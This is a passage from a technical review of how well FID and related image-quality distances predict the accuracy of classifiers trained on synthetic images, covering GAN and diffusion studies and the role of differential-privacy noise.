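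Class counts would have revealed PATE-GAN's missing 8s, but they are nearly useless for generators that produce images for a requested label. Gong and colleagues test only that kind of generation, and Archbold and colleagues reused the real labels, so the counts matched by design. One could instead use a classifier trained on real images to count how many synthetic images actually show each class, provided it recognises the rare class reliably.

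Synthetic test images can make up for a shortage of real ones. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) tested this on chest CT scans without privacy noise. On two measures of a classifier's performance, synthetic scans gave the same ranking of demographic groups as a large real test set. The ranking from a small real test set had a correlation of only about 0.6. Small real test sets were still better for groups with enough images. A private generator that has lost a rare class cannot supply test images for it, so evaluators have to check that class with real images, even though those are scarcest there.

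## The same disagreement without privacy noise

FID and downstream accuracy also disagree for generators trained without privacy noise, so the noise cannot be the only cause. Ravuri and Vinyals ran the first large test on ImageNet in 2019, and later studies repeated the comparison on retinal, skin and satellite images. Their results range from close agreement to clear reversal, where the generator with the better FID usually produced the worse classifier.

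### GANs against likelihood-based models

Ravuri and Vinyals compared BigGAN-deep, then a leading GAN, with two models trained to give real images a high probability. HAM predicts each piece of an image from the earlier ones. VQ-VAE-2 compresses images into grids of codes and learns to generate new grids. For each generator, they trained a ResNet-50 classifier on synthetic images alone. Top-1 accuracy is how often the classifier's first guess is correct, and top-5 accuracy is how often the correct label is among its first five guesses.

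| Training images | Size in pixels | FID | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 128 | 1.61 | 68.8% | 88.8% |
| BigGAN-deep | 128 | 4.22 | 40.6% | 64.4% |
| HAM | 128 | 46.05 | 54.1% | 77.3% |
| Real | 256 | 2.47 | 73.1% | 91.5% |
| BigGAN-deep | 256 | 11.78 | 42.7% | 65.9% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 256 | 38.05 | 54.8% | 77.6% |

At both sizes, BigGAN-deep has a far better FID than its rival but trains a classifier that is 12 to 13 points worse on top-1 accuracy. Compared with real 256-pixel images, BigGAN-deep's images lowered top-1 accuracy by 41.6% and top-5 accuracy by 27.9%, as relative drops. (The paper's abstract swaps these two figures, and Borji (2021), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, repeats the error.)

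The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images got every real test image wrong in four classes (balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula). In six classes, including red fox and strawberry, it was slightly more accurate than a classifier trained on real images. The classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2's images had above 0% accuracy in every class and was more accurate than the BigGAN-deep one in 87.6% of classes.

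The training objectives probably explain part of this. Likelihood training penalizes a model for assigning low probability to any real image, so the model has to cover the whole collection. A GAN only has to produce images that its second network classifies as real, which it can do with a narrower range of images. But likelihood training doesn't guarantee a better classifier. On CIFAR-10, the likelihood-based PixelCNN reached 64.0%, below the two GANs tested (71.9% and 76.4%).

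FID also seems to worsen with small flaws that hardly affect a classifier's accuracy. Ravuri and Vinyals compressed the real training images with VQ-VAE-2 and then decompressed them. The resulting images looked almost identical to the originals, and a classifier trained on them reached 69.9% top-1 accuracy, but their FID was 8.69. With one choice of settings, BigGAN-deep images had a better FID of 7.42, but a classifier trained on them reached only 39.1%.

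### One GAN with different amounts of variety

BigGAN-deep turns random numbers into images. Its truncation setting limits how extreme those numbers can be, so a low value gives more typical images with less variety. Ravuri and Vinyals tried eight values at 256 pixels, including these five:

| Truncation | FID | Inception Score | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20.75 | 339.1 | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 14.37 | 316.3 | 15.7% |
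| 1.0 | 7.42 | 214.6 | 39.1% |
| 1.5 | 11.78 | 109.4 | 42.7% |
| 2.0 | 28.67 | 49.5 | 41.0% |

The Inception Score has a correlation of −0.86 with accuracy, although higher scores are supposed to be better. It doesn't penalise a lack of variety within each class. Ravuri and Vinyals report a correlation of 0.16 between FID and accuracy, but their eight published rows give −0.16. That is a very weak correlation in the expected direction, with lower FID going with higher accuracy.

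A correlation near zero understates how useful FID was in this test. Every increase in truncation between 0.2 and 1.0 improved both scores. They disagreed only above 1.0, where FID got worse much sooner than accuracy did.

Choosing BigGAN-deep's truncation by FID instead of accuracy lowers accuracy by 3.6 points. This is within the range of losses from choosing the private diffusion model's sampler by FID at ε = 1 and ε = 10, so a gap of a few points can arise without privacy noise. The gap at ε = 0.2 is much larger, about 15 points, so noise may well have contributed to it.

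### Seven distances tested on retinal images

If FID's features or formula caused the disagreement, a different distance should predict accuracy better. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, tested this with 24 versions of three generators:

- **StyleGAN3**, a GAN, made photographs of the back of the eye with signs of glaucoma. Its ten versions were checkpoints from training, with FIDs falling from 176 to 17.
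- **Medfusion**, a diffusion model, made the same kind of photograph. Its seven versions used between 5 and 250 sampling steps.
- **DDPM**, another diffusion model, made cross-sectional scans of the retina from sketches of its layers. Its seven versions used between 100 and 400 steps.

For the photographs, the task was to detect glaucoma that needs a referral. The real training set had 78,537 images without it and 2,616 with it, so Wu and colleagues added 75,921 synthetic glaucoma images to balance the classes. They measured F1 for two classifiers. For the scans, they trained two segmentation networks on 200 synthetic examples and measured how well the predicted layers overlapped with the true ones in 50 real scans.

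Besides ordinary FID, they tested Clean-FID, which standardises image resizing, and Fréchet distances calculated on features from CLIP and from RETFound, a network pretrained on retinal images. The other three metrics were KID, CMMD (a kernel distance on CLIP features) and Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD), which used DINOv2 features.

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of versions that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Lower distances are better, so a distance that predicted performance perfectly would have τ = −1.

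| Distance | StyleGAN3 | Medfusion | DDPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 0.69 | −0.24 | −0.14 |
| Clean-FID | 0.69 | −0.24 | −0.14 |
| Fréchet distance, CLIP | 0.69 | −0.33 | −0.14 |
| Fréchet distance, RETFound | 0.64 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| KID | 0.69 | −0.24 | −0.14 |
| CMMD | 0.69 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| FLD | 0.69 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| p-value, all seven | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.05 or more | 0.05 or more |

For StyleGAN3, all seven distances tended to give better scores to checkpoints that led to worse classifiers. For FID, τ was 0.69, which means that in 38 of the 45 pairs formed by the ten checkpoints, the one with the better FID led to worse classifiers. Changing the feature network barely helped, even when the new network was trained on retinal images, because the distances mostly ranked the checkpoints in the same order.

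The diffusion results are less conclusive. With only seven versions, τ has to reach about −0.71 for a p-value below 0.05, so this test could easily miss a moderate correlation. All 14 values for the diffusion models have the expected sign, but the distances agree too closely for these to count as 14 independent results. Three of the Medfusion versions have FIDs within about one point of each other, which makes their order nearly arbitrary.

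Wu and colleagues suggest reduced variety, too few difficult cases and imperfect labels as possible reasons the StyleGAN3 relation reversed, but they do not claim to know the cause. Another possibility is that the early, unrealistic images did little harm because no real test photograph resembled them, while later images were realistic enough for their errors to shift the classifier's boundary.

The glaucoma result may not carry over to private generators, because the glaucoma classifiers also trained on real images. Ravuri and Vinyals found that adding synthetic images to real ones favours different generators than replacing the real ones does. Low-truncation BigGAN-deep images, which did worst as replacements, were the only ones that helped as additions, and they raised top-5 accuracy by only about 0.2%. VQ-VAE-2 did better than BigGAN-deep when synthetic images replaced real ones, but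 worse when they were added.

### Skin lesions and other tests of the feature network

*Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* is closer to the private case, because in its main test it trained classifiers only on synthetic images. It used one type of diffusion model with 16 settings, combining four training checkpoints with four guidance strengths. It used each of 16 quality measures to choose a training set of 8,012 images. It then scored the classifiers by F2, which counts missed cases more heavily than false alarms, averaged over seven diagnoses.

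Images selected using ordinary FID gave an F2 of 0.511, compared with 0.475 for randomly chosen images and 0.542 for real ones. Images selected using FID with DINOv2 features gave 0.485. Inception features therefore did better than those from the newer network, even on images unlike anything in ImageNet. However, the settings selected using the two versions of FID differed only in guidance strength (1.0 and 1.5), so this compares just two settings. With a ResNet-50 classifier, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

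The average also hides large differences between diagnoses. Choosing by FID raised F2 for vascular lesions from 0.548 to 0.680, but gave no measurable benefit for dermatofibroma, the rarest class, which had 92 real training images.

Desai and Narendra (2026), in *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction*, found that the correlation between Fréchet distance and the best classifier's F1 depended heavily on the feature network. Across five data sets, the correlation was 0.52 with CLIP features, 0.11 with DINOv2 and −0.96 with ResNet-18, which is close to the ideal of −1. But each correlation rests on five points, and each point is a different task, such as telling horses from zebras or detecting pneumonia. The correlations are therefore weak evidence of how well the distance would rank several generators for one task.

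A linear classifier trained on the same features predicted F1 almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00. This result is less impressive because the method is itself a small classification test and needs held-out real labelled images.

*Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (Çağlar and Temizel, 2026) found that synthetic satellite images with poor scores could still improve a land-cover model when added to real ones. FID was also sensitive to differences unrelated to realism. Real images of California and Nevada had an FID of 28.7 against a Turkish training set, compared with 2 for other real Turkish images.

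### Comparisons in which the scores agree

The best evidence that FID and classifier accuracy agree comes from *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, in which Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Imagen, a large text-to-image diffusion model, on ImageNet and varied its sampling settings. They describe the two measures as "highly correlated", and the same guidance weight, 1.25, was best for both at the model's 64-pixel stage. This comparison covers only one strong model, so it doesn't show whether the two measures would rank different kinds of generator the same way.

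Other cases of agreement are similarly limited. Ravuri and Vinyals mention an earlier study in which accuracy improved along with FID, but on a smaller scale and only among GANs. *Interpretable Similarity of Synthetic Image Utility* (2025) sorted medical images from two generators into bands by a score meant to predict usefulness. FID was better for the highest band, but this means FID agreed with another score rather than with accuracy.

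FID and classifier accuracy are more likely to agree across different kinds of generator when the generators differ greatly in quality. In Azizi and colleagues' tables for 256-pixel images, the fine-tuned Imagen has an FID of 1.76 and a top-1 accuracy of 65.0%, and an earlier diffusion model has 4.88 and 63.0%. Both beat BigGAN-deep and VQ-VAE-2 on both scores, so the two scores rank only BigGAN-deep and VQ-VAE-2, the original pair from 2019, in opposite orders. The private generators on CIFAR-10 also differed greatly in quality, which is largely why the two scores agreed overall.

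### What privacy noise may add

None of these comparisons shows how much of the disagreement among private generators comes from noise. No published study appears to have measured the correlation between FID and accuracy at several values of ε for a fixed set of generators.

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came fairly close in *SoK*, a survey of synthetic images for privacy. They varied ε from 10 to 500 for two private generators and trained classifiers on the generated images. But they left out FID because their data sets had at most 2,000 images, and judged image quality by eye. Classifiers trained on better-looking images were usually more accurate. For example, training on DP-Sinkhorn's incoherent images gave 56.7% accuracy on skin diseases, while training on images from a diffusion model fine-tuned without differential privacy gave 74.0%.

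The benchmark of differentially private methods by Gong and colleagues gives the closest available estimate of how privacy noise affects the relation between FID and accuracy. Across the twelve methods whose results Lin and colleagues reprint, the rank correlation between the two measures was slightly higher at ε = 1 than at ε = 10, on both MNIST and CelebA. This gives no sign that stricter privacy weakens the relation, but twelve methods are too few to rule that out. If they were a random sample, a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 0.9.

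Pooling results from several values of ε would give a misleadingly high correlation. More noise usually worsens both scores, so they would appear to agree even if they ranked the generators differently at every ε. A fair test must compute the correlation separately for each ε.

Noise probably still makes the disagreement worse. It lowers the quality of a generator's images, which leaves more room to improve one score while worsening the other. The gap between the two private samplers narrowed as ε grew, which is consistent with this explanation.

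Noise can also weaken the link between images and labels, which lowers accuracy without affecting pooled FID. The labels were fairly reliable in the retinal study, where a classifier trained on real photographs agreed with 93% of StyleGAN3's labels. But in Archbold and colleagues' private face study at ε = 1, classifiers trained on the synthetic faces did little better than guessing.

Private data is also often very different from ImageNet, but this is because of its subject matter, and the retinal and satellite studies had the same problem without any noise. Noise could make the problem worse by keeping a pretrained generator's images too similar to the public images it was trained on.

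Differential privacy should make FID more trustworthy in one respect, because a meaningful DP guarantee limits copying of the training images. Without privacy, a good FID can partly reflect such copying. In the skin lesion study, the setting with the best FID also produced the images closest to the real training photographs.

A direct test would be to train the same generators on the same data at several values of ε, and once more without clipping or noise. The 2026 extension of *From Easy to Hard* already reports precision, recall and other fidelity measures for nine methods at ε = 1 and ε = 10, so mainly the runs without noise are missing. Nine methods would again be too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but testing several checkpoints or sampler settings of each would show whether noise changes the relation between FID and classifier accuracy within a method.
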